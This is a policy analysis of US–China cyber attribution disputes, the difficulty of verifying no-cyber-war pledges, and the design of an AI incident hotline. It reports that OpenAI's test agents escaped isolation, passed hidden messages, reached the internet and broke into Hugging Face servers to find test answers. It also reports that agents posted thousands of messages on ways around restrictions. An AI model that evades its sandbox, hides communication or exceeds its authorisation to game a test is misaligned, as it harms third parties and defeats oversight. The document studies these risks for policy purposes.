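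In October, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) accused American intelligence of staging the affair. It described a toolkit called Marble, which it attributed to US agencies. Marble can disguise code and insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic, which could mislead investigators. Marble is a good reason to distrust foreign words in malicious code, but the ability to plant a false clue does not show that anyone planted one here. The American agencies' case also depends very little on such clues, because Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly used stolen passwords and programs already on the victims' computers.

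CVERC was right that the American agencies and Microsoft published little about how they had identified China. It also conceded that attribution is difficult everywhere. Its complaint is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but its own evidence for a ransomware gang or an American plot is much weaker than the evidence it criticises.

The most direct evidence of Chinese responsibility comes from a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials there had connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation understood them as a tacit admission and a warning (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). If the account is accurate, American officials learned more from the meeting than they could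 prove in public, because anonymous descriptions of an ambiguous conversation would not convince a neutral judge.

### The time centre accusation

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Power companies, banks, telecoms networks and the military use its signals. The ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in its public post, according to Fortune (2025).

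In a published technical account, China's national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) said the intruders used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on more than ten employees from March 2022. That September, it said, they stole the password for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. They logged in to that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023, then installed increasingly advanced tools and moved on to a login server and a firewall. CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files.

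CNCERT blamed the NSA mainly because one tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in its design and code. The resemblance is evidence, but the Chinese security company Antiy notes that a group called the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in April 2017. Anyone could have copied it after that. CNCERT dates the new modules to between 2016 and 2018. A module actually written in 2016 would point more strongly to the NSA, but hackers can falsify the dates in their files.

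Chinese investigators had used a similar method in an earlier case at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. Of 41 tools, they matched 16 to the Shadow Brokers leak and judged 23 to be about 97 percent similar, according to Inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense* (2025). They also claimed to have found some of the tools before the leak, but gave no further details. Finding them that early would be much better evidence, because far fewer people had the tools then.

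The ministry's most serious accusation, reported in The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*, is that the NSA was preparing to "disable and sabotage" a ground-based timing system. CNCERT mentions an attempted attack on this system, but the steps it describes in detail end at the login server and firewall and mostly involve stealing data. Those steps could have been preparation for sabotage or ordinary espionage against a centre that serves the military.

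| | Volt Typhoon | National Time Service Center |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the intrusion | Methods, commands and file hashes from several victims | A timeline, descriptions of tools and some server addresses, but no file hashes in the account |
| Evidence of who did it | Little published | Similarity to leaked NSA tools |
| Evidence of purpose | Years of access, tests of industrial passwords, little data theft | The route through the network and the ministry's statement |
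| Support from others | Four allied governments and several companies | No other government, and no company when the accusation appeared |
| Response | China denies it and alleges an American fabrication | The NSA neither confirms nor denies it |

The American case has stronger evidence of intent and is easier to check. CVERC could challenge it only because the Americans had published file hashes, and American researchers cannot test CNCERT's account in the same way. CNCERT did more than the Americans did to explain why it blamed a particular agency. The NSA may well have broken into the time centre, which would be an obvious target, but the published evidence does not show that the agency planned to disrupt timekeeping.

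In August 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for talks on an equal footing and complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*). The Chinese security company 360 told the same newspaper that it had detected North American attacks on timekeeping and other infrastructure in 2025. Under a pledge against pre-positioning, each government could cite its earlier accusations as proof that the other had never intended to comply.

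### What AI adds to the problem

Analysts recognise a hacking group partly by its habits, such as how it names files or which mistakes it repeats. If a Chinese military unit, a criminal gang and a teenager all ask the same AI model to write an exploit, the code may reflect the model's style instead of theirs. A group could also ask a model to imitate a rival's. Speakers at an American Security Project event in December 2025 thought AI-assisted operations were already making it harder to tell espionage, crime and cyber warfare apart.

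AI can also create new evidence. When intruders used Claude Code in 2025, Anthropic could see the instructions they gave it, which victims can almost never see. A request to "find a way to shut down the pumps" would reveal an intruder's purpose much better than a hidden account. But hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with the developer, and Beijing would probably distrust any record from an American company.

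Even if investigators correctly identify the model, they may not know who is responsible, because an agent may act without orders, as in the Hugging Face incident. They would also need to know who was operating the model and what that person had told it to do.

Pledges to require a human decision are particularly hard to check. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese nuclear command network, China would see the same commands whether an American general had approved them or the agent had started on its own. The proof would be on American military computers. A US investigation might find it, but to convince China, Washington would have to show how its forces give orders, and China would have to believe that nobody had altered the records.

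### Would investigators trust each other?

A joint technical review would let experts from both countries examine the same evidence. Jiang suggests something similar for accidents involving unmanned equipment and satellites, possibly modelled on the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Under those procedures, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads an investigation aimed at preventing another crash, and the countries of the airline and manufacturer can take part.

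The main difficulty with applying joint reviews to hacking is that the accused side may be the hacker. If Chinese experts inspected the American power company's network, they could learn how the Americans had found the account and what they had missed. The company could hand over copies of selected files from a machine disconnected from its network, but the Chinese experts might then suspect that the Americans had left something out. Joint reviews would work best for runaway AI agents, because both governments would want to know what had gone wrong. Jiang admits that his recommendations as a whole fall far short of credible, verifiable assurances.

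A neutral attribution body, rather than either rival, could decide whether one of them had broken an agreement. Technical experts from many countries would examine evidence, publish their methods and let other experts review their findings. The body would need a record of accurate judgments, including some that embarrassed each side, before many governments trusted it.

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give such a body its intercepted messages or the names of informants, so the body would often lack the evidence to settle a case. It could still usefully judge individual claims without naming a culprit. For example, it could test whether the five addresses in CVERC's first report connected Volt Typhoon to Dark Power, or ask CNCERT for the 42 files and compare them with the leaked NSA tools. Showing that a claim was weak would not prove the opposite claim, but it would make bad evidence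 more embarrassing to use.

Shared forensic standards would be easier to agree on. The two sides could decide that a public accusation should include file hashes, a timeline, a confidence level and the main alternative explanation. They could also define the words analysts use. For example, the American company Mandiant reported that it had "not directly observed" Volt Typhoon succeed against one product. CVERC treated this as a contradiction of CISA, as The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* explains, but Mandiant had described only what it had seen itself.

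Common standards might help hackers by showing them exactly which traces to hide or forge. But hackers already learn much of this from published reports, so the added risk is probably small. Enforcement is a harder problem, since a government with secret evidence could make an accusation without meeting the standard. Other countries would at least have a clear reason to doubt the accusation.

Making states responsible for attacks from their territory, as Perkovich and colleagues suggest, would help when private contractors carry out the attacks. In August 2026 the US Justice Department identified a Nanjing company as the maker of two hacking platforms and named China's security ministry and army as its clients, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. Under this rule, Washington could demand that Beijing stop the company without first proving which client had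 ordered a particular break-in.

An attack's apparent origin can be misleading. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had removed malicious code from hundreds of American routers that the hacking group Volt Typhoon was using to hide. A rule based only on internet addresses would have held the United States responsible for some of the hacking against it. A better rule would require a government to act after it receives a credible warning, for example by preserving records and disconnecting a server within a fixed time. The complaining government could check whether the server had gone offline, but not whether the same hackers had already moved to another one, which Volt Typhoon could apparently do in two minutes.

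### Why counting chips would not verify a cyber pledge

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often concern how developers build models. Daley, for example, considers a rule for declaring large training runs. These need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so monitors could compare a declaration with chip purchases and power consumption. This would be difficult, and a country might hide some chips, but the monitors would be looking for something large.

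To check how somebody uses a model, monitors would have to know what that person asked it to do, what it did and which computers it affected. The chips running the model do much the same work for a company's own security staff as for hackers. Reading the instructions to tell the two groups apart would also reveal the defender's weaknesses or the attacker's target.

A hacking campaign also needs far less computing than training a leading model, as the low cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD test suggests. A military could hide it among a data centre's ordinary tasks, or run a downloaded model in another country. Monitors could confirm that China had built no new model above an agreed size and still miss thousands of break-ins by models it already had.

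Developers could provide a better check by having software scan their records and report only requests that appeared to break a pledge. This might catch hackers who use a commercial service, like those Anthropic caught in 2025. But an intelligence agency planning to break the pledge could use a private copy of a model on a classified network, where the developer would have no records to scan. Neither government is likely to let the other's software into such a network.

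Verifying chips could still support limits on training new models, and those limits might slow the spread of hacking tools. But a no-cyber-war pledge would also cover hackers who use no AI. By February 2024 Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years, so those break-ins began before today's AI agents existed. A perfect count of China's chips would not have found any of them. The evidence was on the victims' computers, where the hackers deleted selected logs to hide their activity. CISA recommends keeping copies of logs in a central system, which would probably be more useful for checking a cyber pledge than inspecting a Chinese data centre would be.

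## Would a hotline work when AI systems act within minutes?

A hotline would be too slow to interrupt two AI systems attacking each other, but officials could still use it to reach the people deciding whether to retaliate. They could only pass on what their government knew, though, and in the best-documented accident so far, the company responsible took more than a week to find out what its own agents had done.

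### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and searched other organisations' computers for the test answers. By 11 July they were running their own commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers, and they soon spread to dozens of its machines. Nobody had told them to do this, and at least one agent noted that the break-in was probably unauthorised but reasoned that the answers might be there.

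Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the break-in on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July. One OpenAI team had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

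If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the stolen passwords, previously unknown flaws and forged logs would have looked much like the NSA's work. If Beijing had called Washington on 12 July, American officials could not have explained the operation for another eight days. They could have replied that no agency had ordered it, but a guilty government would have said the same.

Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

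VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

### What counts as an incident?

The two governments agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents, but did not define what counts as one. Stanciuc reported that the American side had proposed notices during the New York talks about incidents serious enough to be national security events. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* adds that the notices could cover runaway agents detected anywhere in the world and actions by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack.

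Outside experts differ on how serious an incident should be to trigger the hotline. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The imagined break-in at the Chinese ministry would clearly count, but so would an agent logging in to a shoe shop's website with a stolen password. Triolo therefore wants the governments to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom VOA also cites, expects them to focus on events that cause major physical or economic damage, such as an AI agent unintentionally knocking a hospital's computers offline.

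Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh give the fullest definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and Elmgren also co-wrote the proposal for a standing forum on AI risks. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and endangers life or property so badly that it requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

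The break-in at the ministry might not qualify under their definition or Chan's, because the agents would have copied some files and hurt nobody. Yet Beijing could easily take it for an American operation, the kind of mistake the channel is supposed to prevent. A better test is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack, however little damage it did.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Both governments have reason to report the accidents. They may also want to warn each other about attacks by criminals, but neither would report its own attacks. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile state operations through other channels. That makes sense once somebody knows what happened, but a victim usually has to act before then. The hotline should therefore let a government ask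 "is this yours?" about an intrusion it cannot yet classify.

### Companies have to report first

People who favour an AI hotline often point to the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres. Their staff work round the clock and exchange short, formatted messages, mostly about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees an important difference in ownership. Governments own the missiles that those messages describe, so they know when they have moved or tested one, but private companies own the most advanced AI models, and the US government relies largely on them to volunteer information.

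The summer's accidents support her point. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. American officials could not have warned Beijing about these accidents before the companies reported them.

Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks a hotline is pointless without regulation that also holds developers accountable. She worries that messages between governments would hide failures that a company should answer for.

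Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but that does not show that companies report them. Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because negotiating one takes time.

They have the better argument, partly because a hotline can also help a government learn what its own companies have done. If Beijing had described the intruder on 12 July, American officials could have asked the few companies with models that capable to check their tests. OpenAI might then have started looking a week before its own alarm went off. A reporting rule alone would not have prompted that search, because the company could not report a break-in it had not noticed.

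### Who answers, and what do they say?

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the hotline, because it already hosts the American nuclear centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests unreleased models under agreements with the main American laboratories, would provide the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to interrupt military contacts.

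Neither government has an obvious agency to handle a hotline. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies that could contribute, from the NSA to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model testing or for negotiating with other countries about reducing AI risks. China also divides the work among many ministries and agencies. The Treasury secretary leads the American side of the dialogue, but his department would be an odd place to send an urgent warning about an AI agent that is out of control.

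Jiang, the Fudan University academic, wants a dedicated military hotline. According to The Straits Times, he worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack. A civilian office might have to ask the military what its defences had just done. Godek and Elmgren's proposed forum would bring civilian and military officials together. They also want to adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

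Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Speed matters, according to Al-Sayed, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, suggests that Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, which could include a cyberattack.

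The existing defence telephone link would be a poor model for a channel for AI incidents, because either side must give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. OpenAI's agents spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in a day or two. Such a channel would need people on duty at all hours who could send a message without first arranging a meeting.

Elmgren and Koh want those messages to follow a standard template and stick to technical facts, without assigning blame. Jiang suggests that a government could say an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A useful first notice could also say when the event began, which systems it affected, whether the agent was still running and when to expect the next message. It should explain how to recognise and block the agent's traffic.

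Describing the flaw the agent used is riskier. The victim needs to know about it, but until the software's maker releases a fix, the receiving government could use the same flaw against others. The sender could warn the maker first and give the victim a temporary way to protect itself. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

After the emergency, officials from both countries would review what had happened. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges when nothing is wrong. Staff who have spoken only during accidents may not know whether an unusual phrase is a warning or a translation error.

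### Why Beijing often doesn't answer

The United States and China already have several emergency lines. They agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a defence link in 2008, added video to the defence link in 2015 and opened a cybercrime hotline in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows that the main problem has been getting Beijing to answer.

In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In August 2022, neither the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top American general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

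The closest precedent for an AI accident is probably the balloon incident of February 2023. After a US fighter shot down a high-altitude Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Americans thought the two countries had set up the defence link for this kind of event, but Wei refused the call. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

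Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and her co-author Alison McFarland give an organisational explanation. In the Chinese system, orders flow down more easily than information flows up, and officials below the top have little authority to make decisions. A junior officer who dealt directly with Americans could also face accusations of foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and agreed on a response, which may take days.

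They also think Beijing doubts the value of hotlines. Many Chinese officials compare them to seat belts for a speeding driver, because the United States may send more ships and aircraft close to China if it knows it can talk its way out of a crisis. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick conversation to calm things down could waste that opportunity.

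China did answer in the autumn of 2020. It feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and Milley used the defence link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Unofficial experts had helped by passing Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. Beijing may have answered then, but not in 2023, because it thought an attack could be close and badly wanted to know what the Americans intended.

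If that explanation is right, Beijing would be more willing to hear that an American AI agent had escaped than to answer questions about a Chinese one. A call from Washington to explain an intrusion on a Chinese military network would resemble Milley's. If Washington instead demanded that Beijing explain a Chinese agent in an American power grid, the call would be more like Austin's, and Chinese officials might say nothing until the leadership had chosen a position.

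The maritime safety talks that began in 1998 offer only limited reassurance. International Crisis Group (2022) found that existing crisis mechanisms had contributed to stability, but urged both governments to make better use of their maritime rules and hotlines. Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* argues that the military agreements mostly cover accidents during routine activities and leave out the leaders who would make the key decisions in a serious crisis. An AI forum modelled on the maritime talks could have the same limits.

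The US–Russian link was better at delivering messages. Obama's October 2016 warning about election interference reached Moscow but did not stop the interference, which Russia had already decided on. If someone reads the message, telling a government about an accident that it also wants to contain is easier than dissuading it from a deliberate act.

A written hotline might help. Freeman and McFarland take up a suggestion by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for one that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying. A lower-ranking Chinese officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without taking a position on it. The first US–Soviet hotline also used written messages, so that each side had time to read carefully before answering.

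### Two automated defences and a runaway agent

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and tries stolen passwords on the network of an American naval base in the Pacific. It works through a rented server in a commercial data centre that the Chinese navy's supply office also uses. Both militaries have automated defences that may disable an attacking computer, even outside their own networks.

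| Time | Event | Could a message help? |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent starts trying passwords at the base | No, because neither government knows about the agent |
| 02:02 | The American defence knocks the server offline, and the Chinese supply office loses its connection | No, because nobody could write and read a message in time |
| 02:03 | The Chinese defence disables the American computers responsible, and the base's fuel pumps stop | No, for the same reason |
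| 02:15 | Duty officers on both sides see what looks like an attack by the other military | Yes, each side could say that its defence had acted automatically |
| 03:30 | Commanders propose retaliation | Yes, if they have read the message and believe it |
| 09:00 | The Chinese company reports that its agent has escaped | Yes, Beijing could explain how the exchange began and how to block the agent |

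Each defence has done what its owner designed it to do, but together they have carried out two cyberattacks in about a minute. Jiang warns that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, and that is true of this part. Only rules that each military had adopted beforehand could have prevented the attacks. For example, a rule could let a defence block traffic and disconnect its own side's machines immediately, but require a person's permission before it disabled anyone else's. Each government could adopt this rule without the other's agreement and still protect its own network at full speed.

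At 02:15 the Americans could report that an automated system had disabled a server without a commander's order and that they had switched off the automatic response. They could send this message without knowing about the runaway agent. A Chinese duty officer could acknowledge it without commenting, and Chinese commanders would have the message when they discussed retaliation.

American commanders would be in a harder position if they received only an acknowledgement, because they might take Beijing's silence after it as a sign of guilt. Freeman and McFarland advise Washington to expect less from these channels. Here, that would mean telling commanders in advance that a long silence is normal, even after an accident. It is also optimistic to assume a report at 09:00, since OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had got into other companies' systems.

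Leaders may have more time to decide than the speed of AI systems suggests. A cyberattack that stops a fuel pump is serious, but the United States can retaliate tomorrow as easily as today. The pressure to act within minutes is much greater if leaders think they are about to lose their nuclear command systems. A warning that arrives after an hour could still be useful after the fuel pump attack, but could come too late if leaders fear losing nuclear command.

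Shashank Joshi, The Economist's Washington bureau chief, thinks Americans are unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state cyberattack on infrastructure. Even if they did, he expects limited retaliation rather than an escalating conflict, based on past evidence. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, which quotes him, objects that this assumes an American leader who weighs the evidence carefully.

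Both sides can cite the American military's mistake about a Chinese ship this spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that during the war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' summary of the story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials then looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had also used AI to format the mistake as a standard official report, which made it look more reliable.

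As Joshi might expect, people caught the error in time, but barely. An incident channel probably would not have helped, because the Americans did not know there had been an AI incident until they found the error themselves. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but would have had little reason to trust the answer.

### False and mistaken messages

An attacker could also use the channel to delay a response. Chinese hackers might break into an American port while Beijing falsely blamed a runaway AI agent and asked for six hours to investigate. The United States could do the same to China. The receiving side can manage this risk if it treats a notice as information about intent and never as a reason to stop defending itself. The port could keep disconnecting machines and removing intruders while leaders held off on retaliating.

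The sender can also include facts that the victim can check. If Beijing says it will shut down the agent at 04:00 and lists the agent's network addresses, American defenders can see whether the activity stops. An attacker that keeps this promise gives up at least part of the operation, though it may have a second way in that it did not mention. Someone could also forge a message, so each side would need a secure way to confirm the sender.

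A false claim of an accident should become harder to maintain over time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. A government that blamed a runaway agent could face demands for similar evidence, including the name of the company involved and its records. Beijing might refuse to admit outside investigators even after a real accident, so a refusal would not prove it had lied, though several unexplained accidents in a row would be more suspicious.

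The greatest danger is a message that falsely describes an intrusion into nuclear command systems as an accident, because a victim that waited could lose its ability to respond. But a hotline would also be most valuable after a real accident involving these systems, and no message template can resolve this conflict. This is a strong reason to keep autonomous agents away from such systems, whether or not the two countries have a hotline.

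Honest messages can also be wrong. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role on 21 July, it described the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later, it added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services in the same incident. If Washington had passed the first version to Beijing and Chinese investigators had then found one of the other accounts, they could easily have concluded that the Americans were hiding something. Senders should therefore state in early notices what they do not yet know, and should issue corrections routinely enough that the other side does not take one as an admission of deceit.

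## Do both governments have enough reason to hold back?

Washington and Beijing can run an incident hotline without giving up any hidden accounts in each other's networks. If they promised to stay out of each other's power grids, both would give up an option their militaries may want in a war. Such a promise therefore depends on whether each government fears the other's cyberattacks more than it values the ability to launch its own.

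### Dangers that neither country can avoid alone

Advocates of an agreement often start with an economic argument. According to Tech Policy Press, S. Alex Yang and the law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have a global effect similar to that of the COVID pandemic. American companies would soon run short of parts, for example, if the United States attacked the power supply of Shenzhen's factories, and a Chinese attack that froze American bank payments would leave China's own exporters unpaid.

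*Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) describes a wave of operations by Iran-backed hackers. As part of that wave, at least 12 states reported attacks in July on the industrial controllers of water and wastewater utilities. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of their equipment, and water pressure fell. A US–China pledge would not have stopped Iran, but the attacks showed how easily American water systems can be disrupted.

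Runaway AI agents are another shared danger. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German software wiki this spring, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in this or in the Hugging Face break-in. Khalid wants the two governments to agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an AI system acts without orders.

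Economic exposure is a good reason for restraint in peacetime. It would matter much less in a war over Taiwan, because fighting and sanctions would already have stopped most of the trade. Exposure also makes cyberattacks more useful as a threat, because the more Americans depend on a fragile water system, the more Beijing gains from being able to shut it down.

### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

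The best evidence that Beijing values this threat comes from a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, separate from the AI talks that May. About a dozen officials attended the meeting, led by Nate Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) bases its account on descriptions from current and former American officials.

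The Americans said China did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or the extent to which Washington would view it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubts that Xi and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said China was responsible, but the Americans understood him to be confirming that it was and warning the United States to stay out of a conflict over the island.

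The Chinese embassy did not answer the Journal's questions about the meeting and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. Dakota Cary, a China expert at the security company SentinelOne, thought an official would acknowledge the intrusions only on orders from the top of the government. He believed Beijing wanted American officials to know it had this capability and was willing to use it.

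If Cary is right, Beijing uses its hidden access partly as a deterrent, and Wang could issue the threat without revealing any accounts. A promise to remove the hackers would then weaken China's position on Taiwan. Washington would find it very hard to offer less support for the island in return.

Beijing would also give something up by making a promise that applied only in peacetime. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a cyber exercise whose organisers think Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war. A peacetime pledge that covered Taiwan would forbid those attacks.

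The Geneva meeting also showed where a compromise might be possible. The Americans spent little time on Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign inside American phone companies that let hackers spy on the unencrypted calls and texts of senior officials. US officials considered it a historic failure of counterintelligence but similar to the espionage their own country conducts. They called only the intrusions into civilian infrastructure unacceptable. The two countries could agree on that distinction and continue spying on each other's officials.

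### What the United States would give up

American hackers also work inside other countries' networks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has tried to disrupt hostile hackers by taking down their servers and damaging their tools, under a doctrine called persistent engagement. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* credits this approach with successes against Islamic State propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs.

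The Trump administration has put more emphasis on offence. Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy of 6 March 2026 as promising to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations. The strategy also offers companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). All six parts of the strategy resemble earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), so much of this is likely to outlast Trump.

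On 12 August Trump went further and set up a programme that lets vetted private companies spy on foreign networks and disrupt or destroy systems there, under government supervision. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* describes the programme as a way to fight international cybercrime. Chinese officials who found one of these companies inside a Chinese network would have to trust that it was there for that purpose. On 28 August, Beijing revised its law on mobilising civilians and civilian resources for defence.

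A ban on all intrusions would end US persistent engagement against China, but the loss might be smaller than it sounds. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi find that American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have not meaningfully reduced China's capacity. They still want more such operations, backed by sanctions, export controls and better defences.

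Their advice is compatible with a narrower pledge. Washington could give up hidden access to the computer networks of Chinese power stations and still take down servers that Chinese hackers rent. But it would lose a way to cut power to Chinese bases or ports in a war without bombing them.

### "What they do, we do too"

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi. Trump said that he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks in China, and that "what they do, we do too."

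The comments were unprecedented, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The two CSIS analysts thought Xi had turned the conversation towards American operations and Trump had then conceded that the two countries' activities were equivalent. They considered this a notable concession because American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat, and Chinese hackers remain inside American infrastructure.

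That is a fair reading of what Trump said, though he was answering a question on the spot. He did not say whether he meant spying, pre-positioning or cyberattacks. Beijing can now quote him whenever Washington demands that only China stop.

The remark could also make an agreement slightly easier to negotiate. In 2021 American experts thought little was possible until China acknowledged its offensive capabilities. Trump has now publicly acknowledged American operations, and Wang, in private, came close to acknowledging Chinese ones. Negotiators could begin by discussing the operations both sides conduct, if their governments let them talk about those operations in an official meeting.

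### Where the interests overlap

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times. They coincide more on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | Shared interest | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI agents | Strong, since either side could mistake an accident for an attack | Some of its companies' privacy | Some of its companies' privacy, and time to agree on a position before answering |
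| Criminals and terrorists | Strong, since they threaten both countries | Some methods of detection | Some methods of detection |
| Intrusions into NC3 | Strong in a crisis | Some warning of a Chinese launch, and options against a smaller nuclear force | Some warning of an American launch |
| Wartime attacks on infrastructure | Weak, because both militaries want the option | A way to slow Chinese forces without bombing | A threat that might keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan |
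| Spying | Weak | Intelligence on a secretive government | Intelligence and foreign technology |
| Advanced chips | Weak, because the lead is what they are competing over | Part of its advantage in AI | Whatever it promised in return |

The first two subjects are the easiest to agree on because neither military has to give up a weapon. Nuclear command is harder. Both governments fear an accidental nuclear war, but the United States would give up more than China if both sides stayed out of each other's nuclear command systems.

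Wartime attacks on infrastructure are the main point of conflict. An agreement that left them out could still reduce other dangers, but it would not remove Chinese hackers from American water systems.

### Do American sceptics have good reason to expect cheating?

Many American doubts about Beijing's good faith come from the first AI talks, in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, recalls that his side took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

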